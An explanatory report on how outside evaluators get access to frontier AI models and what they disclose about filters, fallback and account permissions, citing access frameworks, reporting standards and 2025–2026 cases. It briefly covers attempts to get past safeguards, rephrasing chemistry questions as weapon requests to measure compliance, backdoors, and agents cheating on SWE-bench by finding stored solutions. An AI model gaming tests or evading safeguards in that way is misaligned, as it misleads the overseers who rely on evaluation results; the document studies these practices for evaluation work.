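Suppose a university group and the UK AI Security Institute both test how well a new model can hack, using the same benchmark and equally good software. The developer switches off its filters for the institute, but the university group has an ordinary account, so a filter blocks most of its tasks.

Only the institute can measure the model's underlying capability, and the university group can't repeat the test to check the result. Verified-access programs narrow this gap for some customers. Evaluators who need more access have to negotiate with the developer, which decides whom to admit, what to switch off and how long the test may last.

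### From an ordinary account to the model's internals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators' access along three dimensions: what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get.

Evaluators can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the numbers the model computes to produce its answers, or train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). White-box access gives them full access to the model, including its activations and its gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect the output.

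Black-box access covers more than the name suggests. It can include a model with its filters switched off, or even a helpful-only model, because the evaluator still sees only what goes in and what comes out. Those differences within the black-box category matter a great deal when someone compares scores:

| What the evaluator can use | What may still stop a harmful request | Depth of access |
|---|---|---|
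| The public model on an ordinary account | Filters and the model's own refusals | None before release |
| The model with filters off | The model's own refusals | Black-box |
| A helpful-only model with filters off | Very little | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning and some internal numbers | Depends on the version, but fine-tuning can remove refusals | Grey-box |
| All of the model's internals | Very little, since evaluators can alter the model | White-box |

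A report that a model ran with "safeguards off" could refer to either the second or the third row. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) specifies that the evaluated models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only versions. If such a model refuses a task, its score falls for a reason unrelated to its hacking ability.

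Deeper access can also make a measurement more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 60% of the time. An evaluator who asks it ten times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If the API returns the probability that the model gives to each option, the evaluator can read the 60% from a single request. This helps less when the model reasons at length before it answers, because the reasoning may differ between attempts and change the probabilities.

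Information helps evaluators interpret what they see. If they know the system prompt, for example, they can check whether an instruction in it caused a failure. Charnock and colleagues also list training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. Developers can share each of these in varying depth. When METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results, which is useful but much less informative than the results themselves.

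Time limits how much evaluators can do with their other access. In one to three weeks they can usually run existing benchmarks and find obvious problems, but they can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. A large file of internal documents is little use to someone with five days to read it. Deeper access can partly compensate for a short evaluation, since reading probabilities directly takes fewer requests than sampling answers. But more of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. Evaluators with only black-box access may miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) even if they have all the documents.

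### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't say exactly what that is. It refers to three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

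| Level | Access to the model | Time | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and filters that evaluators can turn off | At least 20 business days | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | At least 20 business days | State of the art | A model with much stronger capabilities than the last |
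| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters | More than 20 business days | More innovative | A model whose release depends on the results |

The information also becomes more detailed at each level. At AL1, evaluators learn which topics the developer left out of the training data and how well its filters perform. At AL3, they get the complete internal test reports and the thresholds at which the filters act.

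An ordinary paying account therefore falls short of even AL1. Many of the tests behind public leaderboards also fall short, though that isn't necessarily a fault, since a leaderboard may be meant to measure delivered performance.

Charnock and colleagues partly infer the case for AL1 from the Code. For monitoring after release, the Code asks companies to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and they reason that evaluators need the same versions for a full risk assessment. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code. AL2 has precedents, because OpenAI has let outside testers fine-tune a model and see output probabilities. They found no precedents for AL3. Researchers had tried white-box methods on open models, but no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed one.

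Under the Code, a company has to find qualified independent evaluators unless its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or it has made reasonable efforts and found nobody. The company can choose among qualified groups, so no particular organization is entitled to access. The duty concerns systemic risks, so it does little to help a group that wants to rank models on legal work or mathematics.

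### What companies gave their testers in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded outside testing at eight companies in the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index:

| Company and model | Deepest access that any outside tester got | Longest test before release | Does the company review findings before testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions of the model | Not given | Yes |
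| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks | Yes, except for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's own staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given | No, once the model is public |
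| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | – | – |

A base model is one that hasn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant.

Much of the information in the table comes from the companies' answers to a survey, so xAI may not be as especially generous as it looks. xAI and Google DeepMind didn't name their testers, so outsiders can't ask those testers what access they received. OpenAI named nine groups, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes.

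The table also gives only the deepest access anyone received. OpenAI's testers worked with three configurations: the normal filters, no filters, and a helpful-only or base model. If two of the nine groups disagreed about GPT-5's abilities, a reader would first need to know which configuration each had used.

Most of the recorded periods appear shorter than the Code's 20 business days, or four weeks. OpenAI's longest was shorter, and Google DeepMind's may have been too. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also concluded that no leading company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, which conflicts with xAI's survey answer. They worked from public documents, so they could easily have missed an arrangement that xAI described only to the institute.

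These arrangements are a year old and each covers one model, so the same companies may offer different terms now.

### ARC Prize and the 30-day rule

Evaluators sometimes decline access. ARC Prize withheld its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires zero data retention from every provider, but the test puzzles still have to pass through the provider's servers. ARC Prize therefore calls them "Semi-Private" and expects that some may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private puzzles, because a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private ones have leaked.

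Thirty days of storage would have weakened the first of these defences. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test Fable 5 without handing over the questions.

Some other evaluators had better terms. In 2025, Anthropic's outside safety testers used settings that stored none of their content, according to the Future of Life Institute. The EU Code commits companies not to store or analyse evaluators' test data without permission, but that commitment covers evaluations of systemic risk, and a test of abstract puzzles doesn't clearly qualify.

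Scores for Fable did appear later. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists all three versions:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The page lists June 9 for Fable 5, but its dates seem to be model release dates. It doesn't give the test date or the terms Anthropic agreed to. ARC Prize's policy still requires zero retention, so Anthropic most likely granted ARC Prize an exemption, as it has for some customers.

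The missing ARC-AGI-3 score affected how people described the next model. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in July nearly quadrupled the official record, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reports that ARC Prize put "Fable-class" models at around 20%, and Opus 5's score is only about 50% higher than that. Data retention may not be the whole reason for the gap in the table, since Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either.

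Guanghan Ning, another evaluator with secret puzzles, did publish a comparison. On Witness, Ning's benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5. Unless Ning also had an exemption, Ning accepted a risk that ARC Prize had refused to take.

### Early access

Evaluators who test a model before its release can publish on launch day, when most people are paying attention. Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic with pre-release testing of Fable 5 and published the model's score on June 9. It had the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 in September. Mercor also tested Fable 5 before the launch. That week, Fable 5 ranked first on both evaluators' leaderboards but had no verified score from ARC Prize.

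The developer chooses who gets early access, so it can influence the first impression of a model without changing any score. If a model is good at programming and mediocre at law, giving early access to two programming benchmarks and no legal one will produce flattering launch results. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its testers for this reason. Even a fair choice leaves out evaluators whose conditions the developer won't meet.

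Early testers may also use a different system from the one served to customers. UK AISI had early checkpoints of Mythos 5, and Mercor's early account may have had lighter filters than ordinary accounts. A longer test doesn't remove this problem. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly during 20 business days, so the most thorough evaluators may study a version nobody ends up using.

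A shorter testing period also leaves gaps in the results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a "short testing window" limited the ARC-AGI-3 run to High reasoning effort. Moving from High to Max raised the model's score from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but made no difference on ARC-AGI-1, so its 30.2% score on ARC-AGI-3 might or might not have been a little higher at Max.

Close contact with a provider can change how an evaluator runs a test. OpenAI objected that ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol without API settings that would have helped the model. François Chollet told The Decoder that there had been "a lot of back and forth" with OpenAI about how best to test its models. A small developer without that contact might never get to suggest a better setting. ARC Prize now runs ARC-AGI-3 both with the same minimal software for every model and with features the provider designed, and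 reports the results separately.

An evaluator that depends on early access also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. This pressure is hard to detect, because an evaluator that softens a sentence or drops a test leaves no record of it. Money raises the same concern. ARC Prize announced donations from five AI companies for the development of ARC-AGI-3, and Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators.

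ARC Prize's policy is unusually specific about these conflicts. It bars sponsors from delaying results, requires staff with an interest in a company to stay out of decisions about its models, and sets a 30-day deadline for publication. An academic panel reviews the policy but not each result. ARC Prize's conduct in June is better evidence of its independence than the policy is. It gave up a launch-day score for the most talked-about model of the month rather than relax its rule on secret questions.

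The developer may influence what gets published too. OpenAI's pre-release testers sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish, and OpenAI decides which of their findings go into its system cards. METR published its full report on GPT-5, so the approval process doesn't only suppress results, but readers can't tell how many findings stayed private.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

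A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied this practice on Arena, the voting site then known as Chatbot Arena, and found that a few companies could test unreleased models in private and withhold any scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of 27 variants raises the score even if all of them are equally good. Each one gets a different rating by chance, and the highest of 27 is on average about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 6 rating points, the developer would gain about 12 points from luck.

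Private tests also produce data about what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When they trained a model on different data mixtures, one with a large share of Arena data raised the model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena disputed several of the paper's figures and denied that its policy was unfair. It replied that any developer could submit models and that it published a rating only for the model the developer released. This is a good answer to the problem of luck if the released model's rating comes mostly from new votes. But a company that tries 27 variants still has the other advantage over a company that submits only one, because it can find the variant that Arena's voters really prefer.

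Arena had changed its rules earlier that month, after a different dispute with Meta. Meta had advertised the rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The downloadable version was different and later ranked far lower. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The new rules were meant to make results fairer and easier to reproduce, but they didn't end private testing.

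### When the provider recognizes the account

Arena knew it was testing a special version, even if many readers didn't. An evaluator would have more trouble if a provider secretly treated its account differently.

A provider can easily recognize an evaluator's account. The email address, payment details or internet address may identify the evaluator, and the provider can also search its traffic for the text of a public benchmark. An agreement to store no data or to lift a filter has to apply to a particular account, so an evaluator that negotiates either one can't remain anonymous.

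The provider could set a flag on the evaluator's account that turns off a filter or gives the model more time to reason. The model name in each response would stay the same. The evaluator would accurately report the performance it measured, but no customer would get that performance.

There doesn't appear to be a documented case of an AI provider secretly doing this for an evaluator's account. The Llama 4 dispute comes closest, but Meta submitted a separate model, and its name on the leaderboard included "Experimental".

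In the car industry, products have behaved differently under test than in ordinary use. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

An evaluator can do something similar by running public tasks from its known account and from an ordinary one. If the model passes about 80% of the tasks, detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,000 independent attempts on each account. ARC Prize could try this with its public puzzles but not its secret ones, because the ordinary account would have no agreement on data retention.

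The differences in access that providers openly describe can put evaluators at a disadvantage. OpenAI runs extra checks on individual requests from organizations whose data it doesn't keep, and running a hacking benchmark can make an account look suspicious. A known evaluator may therefore get worse results than an ordinary customer without anyone intending it.

### Reasons to restrict access and reasons to widen it

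Developers have good reasons for not giving every evaluator full access. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one could lose control of the account. Knowing how a filter works would help people get around it. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry what they learn from one to another.

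Giving evaluators access also takes money and staff time. Someone has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busiest weeks before a release. A four-week test may delay the release.

Charnock and colleagues also cite the risk to a company's reputation if testers make worrying behaviour public. That explains why a company might hesitate to grant access, but it is a poor reason from the public's point of view, because the tests are meant to find such behaviour.

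Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the other risks. Evaluators could study a model's internals through a restricted API, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. Accounts could expire automatically and log everything the tester does. They think the leading companies could already provide AL2. Their argument relies heavily on practice in fields such as finance and medicine, and it is weaker for AL3. Some of the tools that would protect secrets on both sides are still too slow or awkward for routine use with large models.

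All of this concerns evaluators the developer has agreed to work with. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues for protecting those who have no such agreement. It reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent testers. Companies' terms often prohibited testing that reveals safety problems, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers who did it anyway risked suspension or even legal action.

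The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections. Many companies promise not to take legal action against them, there are established ways to report flaws, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards for such research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for comparable protection in AI.

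One objection is that attackers would also claim to be researchers. A safe harbor could partly address this by requiring testers to report what they find and cause no harm, but a provider watching the traffic can't always tell in advance who will comply. It may suspend an honest tester before investigating, and a suspension halfway through a benchmark is almost as bad for an evaluator as a ban.

Legal protection and wider access also solve different problems. A safe harbor would let the university group run its hacking benchmark without fear of losing its account, but the filter would still stop most of the tasks. If the developer switched the filter off and required approval before publication, the group could measure the model's underlying capability but might not be allowed to publish the results. OpenAI's 2025 terms had roughly this trade-off. Evaluators who tested the released model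 independently could publish without approval, while those who got the model early, in some cases without filters, needed it.

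## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

After a test, evaluators have to decide how much to tell readers about the access they had. Researchers and government bodies have written guidance on this, but it mostly treats a model's safeguards as either on or off. For Claude Fable 5, that leaves out much of what determined the score. A reader would also need to know:

- the access tier of the evaluator's account
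- whether fallback was on, and which model answered
- the share of tasks that a filter blocked
- the date of the filter, or at least of the test

The date matters because Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in July 2026 and relaxed its biology filter in August. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls any score measured with the filters on "a moving target", since Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

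One way to judge a standard is to ask whether a report on Fable 5 could omit any of these facts and still comply.

### STREAM and reports on dangerous capabilities

STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, often called model cards or system cards. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

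Each criterion has a minimum level and a higher level for full credit, so outsiders can grade a report. The grade reflects only how clearly the developer describes its tests, so a report on a poor test can still score well if the developer describes the test fully.

Under one criterion, the developer must state which versions of the model it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards. If it tested only an earlier version, then to get full credit it must also estimate how that version's abilities differ from the released model's. This would apply to a report based on early checkpoints, such as the Mythos 5 checkpoints UK AISI tested.

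Another criterion requires the developer to list the safeguards that were active in each test, such as classifiers or safety training, and state whether it tried to get past them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard it tried, or explain why it didn't try. If refusals affected the result, it should disclose by how much, for example by giving the number of questions the model refused.

A report that meets only the minimum level could omit most of what happened in a test of a Fable model. When LatchBio ran a biology benchmark on Fable 5.1, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Suppose a developer got the same result on a weapons benchmark, and three of the seven answers were right. At the minimum level, the developer could report a score of 3% and state that classifiers were active and that nobody tried to get past them. A reader might conclude that the model knew very little about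 weapons. For full credit, the developer would also have to disclose the 93 refusals, which would show the reader that the test had barely measured the model's knowledge.

With fallback on, even a full-credit report might not reveal that another model answered some of the questions. If Opus 4.8 had answered the 93 blocked questions, the developer could truthfully report that no question ended in a refusal. Two other rules might still require the developer to disclose the handovers. The developer has to label the model versions it used in each evaluation, which on a strict reading includes Opus 4.8. For full credit, it also has to flag scoring details that readers wouldn't expect and that could meaningfully affect the result. Crediting Fable with another model's answers seems to qualify, but neither rule mentions fallback, so a developer could read them differently.

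STREAM doesn't require a date for the filter either. In their sample text, McCaslin and colleagues give each version of an invented model a timestamp accurate to the second. That works well for a developer that tests a model once, just before release, but less well if the filter changes later and the model keeps its name, as happened with Fable 5 in July.

The first version of STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, so it doesn't cover reports on Fable 5's hacking or programming scores. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward.

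*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three model reports from spring 2025. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison can show where developers started but not whether they have adopted the standard.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should report dangerous capabilities twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The first result shows the worst case, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

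A result with safeguards or without them can mislead if it is reported alone. A model may seem safe without safeguards only because it isn't very capable, and that result doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold on a more capable successor. If a developer publishes only the result with safeguards, readers can't tell how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

Among the companies Bowen and colleagues reviewed, only OpenAI had published results both with and without safeguards, for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, but none with safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta had published only one vague sentence about Llama 3.1.

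To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues ran a small study of four models. They first measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. They didn't have versions of the models without safeguards, so they relied on the questions being harmless enough not to trigger the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

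| Model | Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only by knowledge, but o1's compliance was close to that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored far lower on knowledge. Only GPT-4o combined a lot of knowledge with a tendency to share it, which Bowen and colleagues considered a serious safety concern. They set the thresholds at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and acknowledged that both were arbitrary.

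The study's two columns measure different things, so it isn't a true before-and-after comparison. A model can comply with a dangerous request and still give a wrong answer, so the 50% for GPT-4o doesn't measure how much useful help an attacker would have received.

The method probably wouldn't have worked on Fable 5 either, because its June filters would have sent many harmless chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. An outsider would have needed a version with the filters off, which is why Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to have access to models without safeguards.

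#### What developers have adopted since

McCaslin and colleagues cite Bowen's work and agree that developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards, but STREAM doesn't require it. A developer can meet the minimum by publishing results under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or by stating that it ran no such tests. It can get full credit without a second result if it explains why it didn't produce one.

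Anthropic followed the idea on a few benchmarks in its June 2026 system card, and CAISI tested some American models both ways for its assessment of GLM-5.2.

The proposal is harder to apply than it was in 2025 because access tiers and fallback can now give one model several "after" scores. Turning fallback on or off can change the score even while the safeguards stay on, and an ordinary customer and a security firm with Red Team Access could get different results from the same Opus 5.5 weights.

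"Before" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a model with its filters off or a helpful-only model. The helpful-only version won't necessarily score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, and suggest that the training that makes a model helpful-only may also damage its abilities. A developer that reports only a helpful-only score could therefore underestimate what the released model would do if someone got past its filters.

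### Guidance for outside evaluators

STREAM and FAR AI's proposal are mainly for developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide on automated evaluation for third parties to use. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the group's first guidance document, completed around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. Fable 5 had been out for more than a month by then.

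The Network wants evaluators to "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled" and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test. If they try to get past the safeguards, they should record their methods and the effects. They should also keep full logs and record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the evaluation code.

An evaluator with partial permissions would struggle to follow the first instruction. The Network defines safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, which includes both filters and refusal training. On an OpenAI account with Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its system-level filters but still refused most requests for advanced hacking, so neither "enabled" nor "disabled" correctly describes the safeguards on that account.

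The instruction also leaves some doubt about whether evaluators must tell readers about the safeguards. The Network explicitly asks evaluators to report the model's reasoning effort alongside the results, but only to document the safeguards. An evaluator could note the safeguards in a private file and reasonably claim to have followed the guide.

The Network advises evaluators to look for refusals by reading failed runs. If there are too many to read, they can search for typical refusal phrases or have another model scan the text. A phrase search would miss Fable 5's blocked tasks when the filter returned no text or Opus 4.8 gave an ordinary answer, so the evaluator would have to check the response's other fields.

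The Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference, mainly in case the provider is serving the model badly. This check could have caught the problem. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's score for Fable 5 with refusals counted as failures was almost 40 points below Anthropic's score for Mythos 5. Even an evaluator who knew nothing about the filters would have had good reason to investigate a gap that big, but could easily have put a drop of two or three points down to chance.

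The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves detailed advice on testing agents to other documents. Agent tests are the ones in which a model is most likely to change partway through a task.

#### NIST's drafts

The Network based its guide on NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers choosing and running automated benchmark evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft for voluntary use in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The Network's July guide still linked to the initial draft.

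NIST had said that more guidelines would follow for other kinds of evaluation. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until February 22 on a separate draft about uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. These studies need the same disclosures as benchmarks. If a filter blocks half of the participants' requests, the study measures how much the filtered model helps them, and someone with a higher access tier might get considerably more help.

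An unstated setting can easily make results hard to compare. While investigating how agents cheat on tests, CAISI, NIST's testing center, realized that it had been running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred setting. CAISI discovered the difference only because the other evaluators had posted transcripts of their runs.

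In guidance from November 2025, NIST therefore encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least the configuration they used. It also asks benchmark developers to state what a model should have access to during the test. The SWE-bench case concerned the evaluators' own settings, but published transcripts could also reveal differences in filtering, though only if they include the fields that identify refusals and the model that answered.

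### Voluntary rules and legal duties

These documents don't legally bind outside evaluators. Developers can choose whether to follow STREAM, and evaluators can choose whether to follow the Network's guide. A leaderboard that publishes a Fable 5 score without mentioning fallback may mislead readers, but it hasn't broken any rule its operators agreed to follow.

The EU's rules come closer to an obligation, though mainly for developers. The AI Act is law, although signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Network notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the test was supposed to measure, without interference from other factors, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test.

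If a filter blocks most of a biology test, the score no longer measures what the model knows. A result from an account with special permissions may not apply to ordinary customers. Other evaluators can't repeat the test properly unless they know which filter was running.

These are qualities an evaluation should have, but they don't specify which facts to publish. A developer could claim that its June test of Fable 5 was reproducible because it had kept a copy of the June filter, even though no outsider could use the copy. Whether that is enough depends on who should be able to reproduce the result. Like the Code's rules on access, the requirement concerns systemic risks, so it wouldn't apply to most public leaderboards.

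### What leaderboards require of themselves

ARC Prize has one of the more detailed disclosure policies for a leaderboard. For its first two benchmarks, it publishes the model's outputs, running times, costs and individual scores on the public tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, readers can replay a model's run on each task move by move. ARC Prize also labels the software that ran the model and declares any tools the model could use. It promises to say when it leaves out one of a model's reasoning levels, and why.

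The policy has a rule about missing reasoning levels but no equivalent for filters, fallback or account permissions. That probably does little harm on abstract puzzles, which rarely look like requests for a weapon or an exploit. The reasoning-level rule would be a good example for other benchmarks to follow, because it stops readers from assuming that nobody tried to get a result when it was impossible to obtain.

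Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have started to disclose fallback without waiting for a standard, but for Fable 5.1 one counted tasks and the other counted output tokens. A shared standard would help most with mismatches like this, since both evaluators already want to disclose fallback.

### Would a report on Fable 5 have to include the four facts?

The answers below assume that the report falls within each document's scope. For STREAM, that means a chemical or biological benchmark.

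| Document | Access tier | Fallback setting | Share of blocked tasks | Date of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, minimum level | Partly: full or reduced safeguards | Perhaps, if Opus 4.8 counts as a version used | No | No |
| STREAM, full credit | Partly: full or reduced safeguards | Probably, as an unexpected scoring detail | Yes for refusals, unclear for handovers | No |
| Bowen and colleagues' proposal | Partly: with or without safeguards | No | No | No |
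| Network guide | Partly: safeguards on or off | Probably, as a setting kept with the logs | No, although the logs should allow a count | Only through timestamps in the logs |
| ARC Prize policy | No | No | No | No |

The missing date would be the easiest omission to fix, because an evaluator always knows when a test ran. If the date were published, anyone could compare it with the provider's announcements. The date wouldn't reveal changes the provider didn't announce, but it would have been enough to separate the June scores for Fable 5 from the July ones.

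The access tier is harder to disclose, because the provider may not tell evaluators everything about their own accounts. Anthropic, for example, considers unspecified "account trust signals". Evaluators can report the tier they applied for and the permissions they switched on, but not flags they don't know about.

### Objections to longer reports

#### Cost

Outside evaluators often have little money or time. The Network accepts this, and considers it an open question which of its recommendations these evaluators should prioritize. Developers have more money, but they often write their reports in a hurry before a release.

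Evaluators could report most of what readers of Fable 5 evaluations need with little extra work. The tier, the fallback setting and the date fit in one sentence, and software such as Inspect already counts fallbacks. McCaslin and colleagues also limit the work by offering a three-page template and letting developers describe safeguards once for several tests.

Testing a model both with and without filters could double the cost of a benchmark, and ARC Prize already spends up to $10,000 on a single run and doesn't average over several. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to FAR AI's proposal than to describing a completed test more fully. But the developer could pay for the second run, since only the developer can turn the filters off.

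CAISI found that checking every transcript by hand can be prohibitively slow, so it uses AI models to flag suspicious passages for people to review. Counting visible blocks is simpler because a script only has to check a few fields in each response.

#### Checklists that nobody reads

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that most people never look at the method behind a headline score. If so, a longer method section won't stop them from comparing a blended score with an unblended one. This is a good reason to put the most important facts next to the score, as Artificial Analysis does with its labels.

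That few people may read the details is a weak argument against publishing them, because a few careful readers can correct a result for everyone else. After people discovered that agents could find solutions in the stored history of SWE-bench projects, community members went back through the published logs to see how far this had affected the leaderboard. They could do that only because the logs were already public, though perhaps hardly anyone had read them before then.

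A developer can also complete a checklist without revealing much. Under STREAM, it can meet one criterion by stating that it never tested the model under other conditions. That statement is still useful because readers then know not to assume that a low score would stay low without the filters.

#### Confidential access terms

Some evaluators sign agreements that limit what they can publish, and some details could help attackers. For instance, a list of the questions a filter blocked and those it let through would help someone learn how to get past it.

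McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body then adds a statement to the report about what it saw. NIST similarly suggests that evaluators with secret test questions publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks, or describe their configuration if they can't share any.

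Neither approach fully replaces publication. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details with outside organizations such as government institutes, and argues that publishing more detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. An institute's statement also depends on whether the developer gave it enough information to check.

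Secrecy is rarely a convincing reason to withhold the four facts about Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their main cybersecurity tiers on public help pages, so naming one reveals little. An evaluator with a private arrangement could state that the filters were off without explaining how they work. An attacker would learn far less from the overall share of blocked tasks than from a list of them. If an agreement forbids even these disclosures, the evaluator can at least disclose that the agreement exists, so that readers know the account may have differed from their own.

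## How to design and report a fair comparison

Evaluators can fill most of the gaps in existing standards by reporting an extra page of facts, many of which their tests already produce. Readers can then see when two scores come from different served systems. Evaluators also have to test the models on matching accounts to find out how they would rank under the same conditions.

### A record for each run

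The record below has nine fields. The sample entries describe an imaginary run of Claude Opus 5.5. The last column gives a known case where that field would have helped readers.

| Field | Sample entry | Case in which it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact name sent to the API and the one that came back | Summaries of "the new Claude" that mix Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scores |
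| Provider and interface | Anthropic's own API, through Inspect, with version numbers | GPT-OSS 120B scoring the same at every effort setting on Amazon Bedrock |
| Account type and approved programs | Organization with Defense Access, assigned to this workspace | Booz Allen's ranking of models that refused because testers lacked privileged accounts |
| Retention terms | Provider keeps requests for 30 days | ARC Prize's missing score for Fable 5 in June 2026 |
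| Fallback setting | On, with Opus 4.8 named as fallback model | A ProgramBench score for Fable 5 that came from Opus 4.8 |
| Blocked share by category | Cybersecurity 12%, biology 3%, other 0% | Fable 5's fall from second to 94th place on GPQA Diamond |
| Scoring rule | Blocked tasks count as failures, with the blended score beside it | Fable 5.1's two SRE Bench scores, 22.90% and 10.69% |
| Test dates | November 9–12, 2026 | Fable 5's 60-point fall on BridgeBench |
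| Per-task results | A file marking each attempt as pass, fail, blocked or fallback | The conflicting shares of diverted tasks, 15% and 35%, on Agents' Last Exam |

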